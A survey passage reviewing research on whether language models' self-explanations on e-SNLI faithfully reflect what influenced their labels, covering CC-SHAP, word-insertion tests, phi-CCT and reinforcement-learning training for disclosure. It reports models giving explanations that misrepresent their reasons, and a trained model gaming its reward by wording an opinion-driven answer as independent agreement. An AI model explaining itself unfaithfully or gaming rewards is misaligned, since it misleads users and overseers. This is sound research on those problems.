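Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to eleven language models, using 100 e-SNLI pairs for each. The table shows the results for explanations written after the answer. The chat versions have extra training to follow instructions.

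| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | CC-SHAP, base | CC-SHAP, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 23% | 21% | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 23% | 44% | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 54% | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 25% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 41% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The eleventh model, GPT-2, had an accuracy of 37% and a score of 0.05. The chat version scored higher in four of the five pairs of models, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relationship between a model's size and its score. But six of the eleven models labelled the sentence pairs no better than guessing, so many of these explanations were for labels with little connection to the meaning of the sentences. All the scores are far below 1, and it is unclear what score a faithful explanation should get.

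CC-SHAP also does not directly account for what an explanation claims. A model could draw on "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" in the same proportions for the label and the explanation and still write something false about them. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on ComVE, a dataset about sentences that conflict with common sense, CC-SHAP scores hardly changed. They consider this an advantage and explain that the input contributions stay nearly the same even when the model writes a different explanation. But this means CC-SHAP might not distinguish an accurate explanation from an inaccurate one.

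### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the existing tests measure faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model. In their view, the tests measure *self-consistency* instead, because they change the input and check whether the model's outputs remain consistent with each other. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways and still appear consistent. A consistent result is also provisional, because another change to the input might expose an inconsistency.

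As evidence, they point out that the tests give conflicting results. Depending on the test, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2 7B's e-SNLI explanations counted as faithful. The highest figure came from a test that inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them. Across five tasks, CC-SHAP agreed most often with this test, but on e-SNLI their correlation for individual models ranged only from −0.06 to 0.12.

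The tests may disagree because each correctly measures something different. Some examine explanations written before the answer, and others examine explanations written after it. The conditions for passing also differ, since some tests require the answer to change and others require it to stay the same. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer when it explained first, so it scored about 0% on the former and about 100% on the latter.

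Parcalabescu and Frank are right that passing such tests does not establish faithfulness. But if self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as they say, an inconsistent explanation cannot be fully faithful, so failing the tests can still be informative. Their criticism also has less force if an explanation only has to report which parts of the input influenced the decision, because changing the input tests this directly. Observing outputs will never be enough if the explanation should describe the computation inside the network.

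They accept that their criticism also applies to CC-SHAP, but say that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's inner workings. This advantage is small, because CC-SHAP does not examine the model's weights or internal states. They also say that it needs no edits to the input, but it calculates Shapley values by hiding input words and recording how the output probabilities change. This gives more detail than checking only whether the answer changes. Wiegreffe and colleagues' gradients do depend on the weights, but they too describe only how the output responds to changes in the input. Later work can blur the distinction between faithfulness and self-consistency. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which includes e-SNLI in a study of compressed models, lists CC-SHAP as a faithfulness metric but describes it as a check of self-consistency.

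Parcalabescu and Frank also say that nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful for checking these measures. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* describes a way to create one by editing the facts stored in models. For example, one copy of a model receives the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation a higher score, which a measure that scored at random would do half the time.

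The four tasks did not include NLI. On three of them, CC-SHAP preferred the faithful post-hoc explanation in 47% to 56% of cases, which is close to chance. On the fourth, an analogy task, it did so in 35% of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B, but these results are hard to interpret because the edits often seemed to fail. CC-SHAP still did better than the other two measures for post-hoc explanations, partly because those measures often gave both explanations the same score, which counted as a failure.

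### Human highlights and measured faithfulness

Researchers can also compare the words that e-SNLI's annotators highlighted with those that seem to matter to a model. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether word attributions (importance scores for input words) that agree more closely with people are also more faithful. Their study did not cover written explanations.

They took the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores and either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then measured how much of the model's original prediction signal remained:

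retention = (s(kept words) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input)),

where s is the model's score for its prediction. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random selections that the chosen words beat, so 50% is chance.

Basu and Chakraborty measured agreement with people by dividing the number of words chosen by both the attribution method and the annotators by the number chosen by either. On e-SNLI, this overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate for GPT-2, DeepSeek or Mistral (all |r| < 0.04). This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human approval is not a test of faithfulness. With about 400 pairs per model, the study could easily have missed correlations below about 0.14, and random error in either measure would also have made a real relationship look weaker.

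The win rates depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the other words. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, so the same highlights looked faithful under deletion and worse than random under replacement. For Qwen, the two methods gave nearly identical results, 77.3% and 77.5%. They did not test the Shapley values that CC-SHAP uses, but those values also depend on how the model responds when words are missing.

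## Testing whether explanations mention what changed the decision

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the input. If adding one word to a pair changes the label from "neutral" to "contradiction", that word influenced the new label, and an explanation that omits it has probably missed part of the reason. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, built one test on this idea and another that works backwards from the explanation to the input.

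### Inserting words

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with the rest of his symphony around him, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model chose neutral and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed to contradiction and the explanation became "A man is not a tall person." The new explanation doesn't mention "blue", so it fails the test.

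To find words that change a model's prediction when inserted, Atanasova and colleagues trained a T5-Base model as an editor. It learned to fill in one to three consecutive hidden tokens of an input, given the label that the model under study had predicted. They then gave the editor a different label and had it propose four candidate insertions at each of four random positions. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. An explanation passes if it contains at least one of the inserted words.

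They applied the test to Hase and colleagues' four T5 designs. In the ST designs, a separate classifier receives the explanation, and the generator in the RA designs receives a label to explain. The table shows the e-SNLI results.

| Design | Inserted words | Label changed | Words missing from the explanation, as a share of changed labels | Failures, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
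| MT-RE | Random | 38.85% | 60.38% | 23.46% |
| MT-RE | Editor | 51.73% | 56.13% | 34.15% |
| ST-RE | Random | 37.14% | 54.26% | 20.15% |
| ST-RE | Editor | 42.28% | 69.68% | 24.18% |
| MT-RA | Random | 37.17% | 54.92% | 20.41% |
| MT-RA | Editor | 42.17% | 49.33% | 25.16% |
| ST-RA | Random | 35.20% | 57.82% | 20.35% |
| ST-RA | Editor | 38.21% | 64.80% | 28.47% |

When an insertion changed the label, the explanation usually did not mention the insertion. The last column does not estimate how many of a model's explanations are unfaithful, because the test examines only explanations of altered pairs, and a search with more positions and candidate words could find more failures.

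Camburu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that explaining before predicting might make a system more faithful. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the designs, and the editor's results on e-SNLI could hardly support one because the figures are inconsistent. The last column of the table should be the product of the two before it, but this holds only for the rows with random words, not for any of the editor rows. For MT-RE with the editor, 56.13% of 51.73% is 29.0%, but the table lists 34.15%. Recalculating all four editor rows would make ST-RE the worst design, at 29.5%, instead of MT-RE.

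### Rebuilding the input

The other test checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same label. Many e-SNLI explanations fit a template such as "X is the same as Y". Atanasova and colleagues used X as a new premise and Y as a new hypothesis, then ran the model on this new pair. If the explanation gave the real reason, the model should predict the same label.

One premise describes many people talking outside a building with a sign, and the hypothesis is "The people are having a chat before going into the work building." The model labeled the pair neutral and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The rebuilt pair was "People are talking" and "They are having a chat." The model labeled this pair entailment, with an explanation that one sentence rephrases the other. The difference between talking and chatting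 is therefore unlikely to have caused the first label. The model may have labeled the original pair neutral because of the work building, which the explanation does not mention.

| Design | Pairs rebuilt | Failures, as a share of all pairs | Failures, as a share of rebuilt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE | 39.49% | 7.7% | 19.5% |
| ST-RE | 39.99% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| MT-RA | 44.87% | 7.8% | 17.4% |
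| ST-RA | 43.32% | 9.3% | 21.5% |

The last column follows from the other two. (The paper's text puts the e-SNLI failures at up to 14%, but its table goes no higher than 9.7%.)

The researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the pairs, although they write that the known templates cover 97.4% of the human explanations. That figure probably comes from the 2019 search for contradictions, where it also included explanations that had a negation but fitted no template.

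The rebuilt inputs can also look nothing like the captions the model trained on. "A violin is an instrument" gives the premise "a violin" and the hypothesis "an instrument", so a changed label may only reflect the unfamiliar format. An unfaithful explanation can pass the test too. Suppose the stick classifier comes with the explanation "One cannot hold a stick and be empty-handed." The rebuilt hypothesis still contains the classifier's cue word, "empty-handed", so the classifier gives the same answer.

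### Why mentioning everything is not enough

A model could explain every label by copying the premise and the hypothesis. The copy would always include the inserted word, so the model would never fail the insertion test, but its explanations would not show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues pointed out this gap in a 2024 paper and argued that a useful explanation also has to leave out what did not matter.

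They also objected that the test only registers changes of label. A word that raises the probability of a label from 49% to 51% may count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although the second has a far larger effect.

Their replacement, the *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT), works in three steps:

1. Record the model's probabilities for the labels before the insertion (P) and after it (Q), and measure the shift by the total variation distance, TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where x runs over the labels. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other labels.
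2. Record whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.
3. Calculate the correlation between shift and mention over many insertions.

For example, Llama 2 70B received a premise about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, with the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny." It gave neutral a probability of 75.0% and contradiction a probability of 23.6%. After the researchers described the horses as "joyous", neutral fell to 4.9% and contradiction rose to 94.4%, a distance of about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This example raises the correlation because the probabilities shifted a lot and the explanation mentioned "joyous".

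Because a mention is a yes-or-no matter, the correlation can also be written as

CCT = [(mean TVD with a mention − mean TVD without one) / standard deviation of TVD] · √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word. A model gets a positive score only if the words it mentions had larger effects, on average, than the words it leaves out.

Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models using prompts with 20 examples and their human explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and kept the 20% of insertions that another language model rated most sensible. The table gives the e-SNLI results, with the failure rate as a share of the insertions that changed the label.

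| Model | Order | Label accuracy | Failures on the insertion test | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Label first | 57.7% | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| 7B | Explanation first | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0.141 |
| 13B | Label first | 67.1% | 39.4% | 0.227 |
| 13B | Explanation first | 55.5% | 45.5% | 0.189 |
| 70B | Label first | 85.5% | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| 70B | Explanation first | 74.9% | 37.2% | 0.304 |

The largest model scored highest, but the 13B model was no better than the 7B model when the label came first. At every size, explanations written before the label scored lower than those written after it.

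The two tests lead to opposite conclusions on ECQA, a set of five-choice commonsense questions. The 70B model failed the insertion test slightly less often on ECQA (24.1%, label first) than on e-SNLI, which suggests that its ECQA explanations are more faithful. But its CCT score on ECQA was only 0.083, which suggests the opposite. ECQA's human explanations justify the right answer and argue against the wrong ones. The model imitated them, so its explanations were long and mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words affected its answer.

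### A version that needs only the text

The CCT requires label probabilities, which providers of proprietary models often withhold. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to measuring influence by whether the label changed, but keeps the correlation. The new measure is called *phi-CCT* because the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is known as the phi coefficient.

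An invented set of 100 insertions shows how it works:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the label (influential) | 30 | 20 |
| Did not change the label (harmless) | 10 | 40 |

The phi coefficient multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

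φ = (30 · 40 − 10 · 20) / √(50 · 50 · 40 · 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41.

The older test uses only the top row, where the explanations missed 20 of 50 influential words, a failure rate of 40%. If the explanations had mentioned 30 of the harmless words instead of 10, that rate would still be 40%, but φ would fall to 0, because mentioned words would be no more likely to be influential than unmentioned ones. If the model copied out every input, the "not mentioned" column would be empty and the formula would give 0/0, which researchers treat as no correlation.

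Across all the models, datasets and prompts in the 2025 study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, compared with 6% for the older test. Like the older test, however, phi-CCT ignores shifts in probability that don't change the label. In one example, the premise has children napping on a floor and the hypothesis has children playing childish games. Inserting "gloriously" before "playing" moved the probabilities by 0.21, and the new explanation mentioned the word, but the label remained contradiction. CCT treats the word as moderately influential, while phi-CCT treats it as having no effect. Siegel and colleagues found that such cases were fairly rare and made little difference to the overall scores.

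### Model size and explanation length

The first version of the 2025 study covers 62 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, half of them pretrained and half instruction-tuned versions of the same models. A later version covers 75, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers evaluated 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets, including e-SNLI. Larger models generally had higher phi-CCT scores.

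Instruction tuning had no such consistent effect. On both e-SNLI and ECQA, the models that wrote shorter explanations scored highest. On e-SNLI, these were the pretrained models. Their prompts contained human explanations, and they closely imitated the length of these explanations, which are shorter than what instruction-tuned models write by default. The pretrained models therefore mentioned fewer inserted words, both influential and harmless. On ECQA, the human explanations are longer than those of the instruction-tuned models, and the instruction-tuned models scored highest.

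Length instructions had a similar effect. Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher on both correlations when the prompt asked for concise explanations than when it asked for comprehensive ones. Siegel and colleagues explain that few randomly inserted words are influential, so a model loses more by mentioning too many words than by mentioning too few.

In the invented table, explanations mention 60% of influential words and 20% of harmless ones. If these rates stay the same but only 50 words in 1,000 are influential, the explanations mention 30 influential words and 190 harmless ones, and φ drops from 0.41 to about 0.21. A model's score can therefore halve even though its explanations mention each kind of word at the same rate as before. This makes it risky to compare phi-CCT between datasets, or between models whose labels change at different rates.

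The later version of the study therefore adds a measure called F-AUROC. The researchers ask for explanations of five different lengths and, for each length, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless words mentioned. The score is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. The invented table gives one point on such a curve and an area of 0.70, which stays the same however rare influential words are.

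F-AUROC also rose with size within each model family. Larger models could mention more of the influential words without mentioning more uninfluential ones. Instruction tuning and length instructions mostly reduced either omissions of influential words or mentions of uninfluential ones while increasing the other.

Siegel and colleagues offer an explanation for their results that doesn't require larger models to have more insight into their own decisions. If a task has one natural solution and a model is good enough to use it, the model's explanations will be right even if it has only learned to make them convincing, because a convincing explanation will describe that same solution. "Joyous", for example, may well have influenced the label for the same reason that a person would give. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing this with tasks that have several plausible solutions, but did not do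 so.

### Problems with counting mentions

These tests search the explanation for the inserted word, and the later ones also accept words with the same stem. When the 2025 study changed "Boys playing" to "Boys melodramatically playing", Qwen 2.5 32B generated an explanation that the text gives no information about whether the playing is "melodramatic", which matched because it has the same stem. A synonym such as "theatrical" would not have matched. The search also misses explanations that mention only a consequence of the inserted word. If "wooden" turned the horses in a premise into statues, "A statue is not an animal" might be an accurate explanation, but it would fail the test.

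Atanasova and colleagues read the explanations for 100 test items from each model, 800 in all, to check for paraphrases of the inserted words, and found none. This suggests that such paraphrases are rare in T5 models trained on e-SNLI, whose annotators had to reuse words from the pair. It is weaker evidence about chat models, which word their explanations more freely. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to recognise mentions, but early results suggested that this would introduce its own errors.

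The search is also too lenient, because it counts an explanation as mentioning the inserted word even if the explanation calls that word irrelevant, and it gives full credit to an illogical explanation that contains the right word.

The inserted words can be unnatural, too. One example in the 2024 paper changes "A person is in front of a brick wall" to "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall." People don't write such sentences, and a model's reaction to one may reveal little about how it handles ordinary pairs. In the 2025 study, the researchers found that many insertions in the most natural fifth were still quite odd, so they kept only the most natural twentieth. Since they insert only adjectives and adverbs, the results also don't show whether explanations accurately reflect the influence of nouns and verbs, such as "stick" and "holds".

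The test misses some influential words because another word already determines the label. If the premise has a man running and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping", inserting "motionless" before "man" cannot change the label from contradiction, even if the model uses both "motionless" and "sleeping". The test then counts an explanation that cites "motionless" as mentioning a word that had no effect on the decision.

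A more basic difficulty is that an inserted word may change the label indirectly, by changing how the model uses the rest of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the explanation should still mention the insertion, since adding it changed the label. They also argue that indirect effects are probably rare, particularly with insertions rather than deletions. They left this for others to test.

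There is some reason to doubt that such effects are rare in e-SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and to contain modifiers, so a model might switch from entailment to neutral after any added adjective, whatever it means. Llama 2 70B made this switch when "takeout" was inserted, and explained that a bald person in green clothing "does not imply that they are a takeout person". This explanation passes the test, but if the model was reacting to the presence of an extra adjective, it is still wrong about how the word affected the label.

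Human explanations of neutral pairs usually name whatever the hypothesis adds to the premise. A model that imitates these explanations will mention an inserted adjective in just those cases where the adjective makes the pair neutral. This may partly explain why CCT scores were higher on e-SNLI than on the other datasets.

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency also applies here, but Siegel and colleagues reply that a changed output reveals something the model's decision depends on.

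### Inserting a user's opinion

To avoid unnatural wording, the researcher might add an opinion to the prompt instead of an adjective, such as "I think the answer is neutral." Users do write such things, but their opinion has no bearing on whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. If adding it changes the label to neutral, an accurate explanation would have to mention that the user's opinion influenced the model's answer.

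A single sentence could explain the effect of "joyous" both convincingly and accurately, but an accurate explanation that cites an opinion is unconvincing. A model that has only learned to sound reasonable should therefore do badly when an opinion changes its decision. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased the prompts of language models and found that the models' chain-of-thought explanations could systematically misrepresent the reasons for their answers.

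*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* applied a test of this kind, along with CC-SHAP, to *quantized* models, whose parameters are stored in fewer bits to save memory. The study compared six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, before and after compression by three common methods. An explanation failed the bias test if it did not reflect a bias researchers had added to the examples in the prompt. Compression lowered faithfulness by up to 3.9%, though this figure is not specific to e-SNLI. Larger models kept more of their faithfulness, but no compression method was consistently best at preserving accuracy, explanation quality and faithfulness together.

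In the same study, 48 people rated self-explanations for e-SNLI pairs. Their ratings of coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5% after compression. Neither of the study's two faithfulness measures was phi-CCT, so its results can't be combined with those of the 2025 study to tell whether compressing a large model cancels the benefit of its size.

Cheah and colleagues, who base a training target on phi-CCT, tested two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, by inserting random words and user opinions. Before any extra training, phi-CCT scores were close to zero on e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, so whether an explanation mentioned an insertion indicated almost nothing about whether it had influenced the decision. These scores don't show that the newer models are worse than the older and slightly smaller Llama 2 7B, which scored 0.245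 on e-SNLI, because the two studies used different measures and different procedures for choosing insertions.

Mentions of a user's opinion are also harder to interpret. Suppose the user suggests "neutral", but the model keeps its original label and explains, "You suggested neutral, but holding a stick means that the adult is not empty-handed." Because the opinion did not change the label, phi-CCT counts the mention as an error, even though the explanation correctly reports that the model did not follow the opinion.

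## Training models to disclose what influenced them

If researchers can test whether an explanation mentions what changed a label, they can also train a model to pass the test. The training signal has to come from observing the model rather than from human explanations, because the right explanation depends on what influenced that particular model. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is "A model posing to look as if she's a real female soccer player" and the hypothesis is that a model is doing a shoot. When Cheah and colleagues inserted "smilingly" before "doing", Qwen3 8B switched from entailment to neutral, while Llama 3.1 8B kept entailment. Qwen's explanation should therefore mention the smiling, but Llama's doesn't have to.

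### A game with a simulator

Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training two T5 models together. One labelled pairs and explained its labels, using their MT-RE or MT-RA design (only MT-RA gives the generator the predicted label). The other was a simulator that tried to predict those labels. The explaining model still learned from correct labels and human explanations, but each of its explanations also earned a reward:

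r = α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

The first term is the probability the simulator assigns to the model's output ŷ given the sentence pair x and the explanation e. The second, a penalty for leakage, is the probability it assigns to ŷ given e alone. The reward applied only to explanations, so the model did not learn to choose labels the simulator would predict.

The penalty was mild at α = 0.8, the value used for reinforcement learning. An explanation that merely states the label gets a reward of about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An explanation that raises the simulator's probability for the label to 0.9 with the pair, but leaves it at one third without the pair, gets 0.72 − 0.07 = 0.65. If it raises the probability only to 0.8 with the pair, the reward is 0.57, which is less than for stating the label.

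Because an explanation consists of whole words, the simulator's error can't be used directly to calculate small corrections to the explaining model. Hase and colleagues tried two methods to address this. One was reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. The other ran the models on the chosen words but treated each choice as a weighted mixture of all possible words when calculating the corrections. The table shows the effect on LAS, which measures how much explanations help a simulator, adjusted for leakage.

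| Design | Dataset | Without the game | Approximate corrections | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE | e-SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| MT-RA | e-SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| MT-RE | CoS-E | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| MT-RA | CoS-E | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

Only one of the four changes with approximate corrections was statistically significant, the one for MT-RE on e-SNLI, and those explanations still misled the simulator on balance. That gain was also smaller than the variation between runs of the same design without the game. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about its results. The penalty had some effect on leakage. With approximate corrections, the share of MT-RA's CoS-E explanations that gave away the output fell from 85.58% to 75.21%.

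Hase and colleagues also warn that two models trained together may drift from human usage, for example by settling on phrases that help the simulator but mean little to people. Like LAS, the reward can be high even when the explanation doesn't name what produced the label.

### Rewarding accurate mentions

Cheah and colleagues replaced the simulator with a direct check on the model under study. Their training examples come from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, and each goes through four steps:

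1. Insert a random adjective or adverb into the input, or add an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The opinion always favours a wrong answer.
2. Compare the model's answers with and without the insertion. If they differ, the insertion was influential.
3. Give the model the altered input together with its answer, and have it write an explanation.
4. Reward the explanation with 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out a harmless one, and with 0 otherwise.

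This is a per-example version of phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. Nobody has to write a correct explanation in advance.

The model learns through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. For each altered input, the model writes 16 explanations. If four earn a reward of 1 and the other twelve earn 0, the average is 0.25, so GRPO makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, none is above or below the average, and the model learns nothing from that input.

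Half of the insertions in each dataset were influential and half were harmless. If nine out of ten had been harmless, a model could have earned 90% of the reward by never mentioning any. With equal halves, a model that always or never mentions the insertion earns an average reward of 0.5 and has a correlation of zero. But the balance also raises the final scores, because phi-CCT falls when influential words are rare. A model that mentions 83% of influential insertions and 17% of harmless ones scores 0.66 on a balanced set, but about 0.36 if one insertion in twenty is influential.

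### Detection without disclosure

Before rewarding explanations, Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models could learn to detect influence. They fine-tuned each model to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its decision. According to the text of their paper, the correlation between predicted and actual influence on random words rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen.

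The paper's tables support the general finding but not all of these numbers. Qwen's starting score on the test set was 0.239, and the 0.110 comes from the training set. Llama's 0.537 is not in the table. For tests on random words, the table gives 0.114 for the Llama model trained on random words and 0.667 for the one trained on opinions, and tests on opinions show a similar reversal. The row labels are probably swapped, which would make Llama's detection scores 0.667 for random words and 0.623 for opinions. For opinions, the text gives 0.664 and 0.607, but these are the disclosure scores from reinforcement learning. In the detection table, Qwen rises from −0.049 to 0.592.

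A related study suggests that this kind of detection is a real ability. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, among other things, whether removing part of an input (such as a hint) would change their own answer or another model's. Explainers that had started from the model they were explaining were generally better at this kind of task than other explainers, even more capable ones.

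The models that had learned to detect influence did not disclose it when asked to explain an answer. They often gave generic explanations, for example that the inserted word had not affected the decision. Reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves raised disclosure, as the phi-CCT scores in the table show. The table's test sets combine e-SNLI and Social-IQA, and its new datasets, ComVE and StrategyQA, were not used in training.

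| Model | Trained to disclose | Random words, test | Random words, new datasets | Opinions, test | Opinions, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 0.048 | −0.073 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random words | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.178 | 0.108 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B | Nothing | 0.210 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random words | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.138 |
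| Qwen3 8B | Opinions | 0.208 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches models to detect an influence and reinforcement learning teaches them to disclose it. However, they changed the task as well as the training method. The supervised models practised answering yes or no to a direct question, so there was little reason for their free-text explanations to change. Supervised training on explanations that disclose the influence would have been a fairer comparison.

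Disclosure of opinions carried over to new datasets, strongly for Qwen and weakly for Llama. Disclosure of random words hardly did, with scores of 0.070 and 0.093. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. The clearest case on the test sets was Llama's score on random words, which rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. The paper's text reverses this result, describing it as transfer from random words to opinions, and suggests that training on arbitrary adverbs forces a model to learn a general rule linking influence to disclosure. But the table shows a score of only 0.057 in that direction, against 0.038 without training, so it doesn't show the transfer that the paper is trying to explain.

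### Earning the reward without explaining the decision

Cheah and colleagues checked two ways a model might game the reward. It could write less to reduce the risk of a wrong mention, or copy long stretches of the input to make sure of a correct one. They found no significant increase in copying, but explanations did become shorter, particularly those that left out the insertion. Shortening all explanations uniformly couldn't produce a high correlation on balanced data, so brevity alone doesn't explain the scores, but users do get less information.

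Neither check covers whether the influence is described accurately. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a bicyclist is riding down the road and the hypothesis is that he is fixing his bike. Qwen labelled the pair a contradiction, but switched to neutral when the prompt added that a colleague favoured neutral. Before training, its explanation was that the premise doesn't mention fixing a bike. After training on opinions, it gave much the same explanation and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." The new explanation earns the full reward because it mentions the colleague. A reader would think the model had reached the answer independently and agreed with the colleague, when the colleague's opinion had changed the answer.

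A model might also earn most of the reward for disclosing opinions by following a simple rule: mention the opinion whenever it matches the answer. Since the opinions always favour wrong answers, a fairly accurate model will seldom give the favoured answer unless the opinion changed its answer. The model could follow this rule without knowing how it reached its answer, and the rule would work on any multiple-choice dataset, which could be why disclosure of opinions transferred so much better than disclosure of random words. Qwen departed from the rule on at least one Social-IQA question. It gave the answer that the user's family favoured, but would have given it anyway, and after training it correctly didn't mention the family's opinion. One example can't show whether the model usually follows the rule, and Cheah and colleagues do not report how well the rule alone would score.

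Good explanations can also receive no reward, because the search for mentions misses some variants of the inserted word. Before training, Qwen explained its switch to neutral in the soccer pair by pointing out that the premise doesn't mention smiling. This was probably the right reason, but it received 0 because "smiling" did not count as a mention of "smilingly". In another pair, "education level" did not count as a mention of "educated". Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from learning to repeat the exact word.

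### When the decision changes too

Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these records. But training changes the model, so an insertion that once changed its answer may no longer do so. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old records, and they measured neither this drift nor any change in accuracy.

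The paper is also unclear about which decisions the final scores refer to. According to one passage, evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, but according to another, it uses the original model's. In the paper's e-SNLI examples, the answers are the same before and after training, which fits the second description. If that description is right, the trained model was explaining the original model's answers. Li and colleagues also train a copy of a model to explain the original, which they keep fixed, and they concede that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

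In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to state rules for how it handles certain requests, such as those encouraging discrimination, and rewarded agreement between the rules and its responses. When they trained only the rules, another model's predictions of refusals based on those rules improved from 36% to 92%. When they trained the responses to follow the rules, the failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both results are useful, but only the first kind of training makes the model better at describing what it already did. Agreement can rise either way, so researchers who want faithful explanations need to check whether training changed the model's labels.

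### Examples made from the model's own behaviour

Imitation can still play a part if the examples come from the model under study. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built such examples for two versions of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2. They hid each input word in turn behind a placeholder and recorded how far the probability of the model's prediction fell:

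influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They treated the word with the largest drop as the correct explanation for that model and input, and presented it in three styles. In *attribution*, the model names the word; in *redaction*, it rewrites the input with the word hidden; and in *counterfactual*, it replaces the word to change the label. They trained the model on 50,000 examples of a style, mixed with 10,000 of its original instruction examples. They then counted an explanation as faithful if editing the input accordingly changed the model's label. The table shows the share of faithful explanations on SNLI.

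| Style | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Redaction | 24.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Counterfactual | 7.6% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |

Training improved all three styles for the smaller model but only attribution for the larger one. Attribution also transferred best between tasks. After training on the sentiment of short messages, the 13B model scored 7.2 points higher on SNLI. Training in one style sometimes helped with another, even though attribution requires a word that supports the label and the other two require a text that undermines it.

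A faithful explanation can still score low, because in many inputs no single word can change the label. On the sentiment task, even the constructed examples passed the test only about a third of the time. The score could also rise without explanations becoming more faithful. If training on attribution made the models less certain of their labels, hiding a word would change those labels more often. After this training, accuracy on SNLI fell from 76.0% to 68.5% for the 7B model and from 81.4% to 65.3% for the 13B model, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop.

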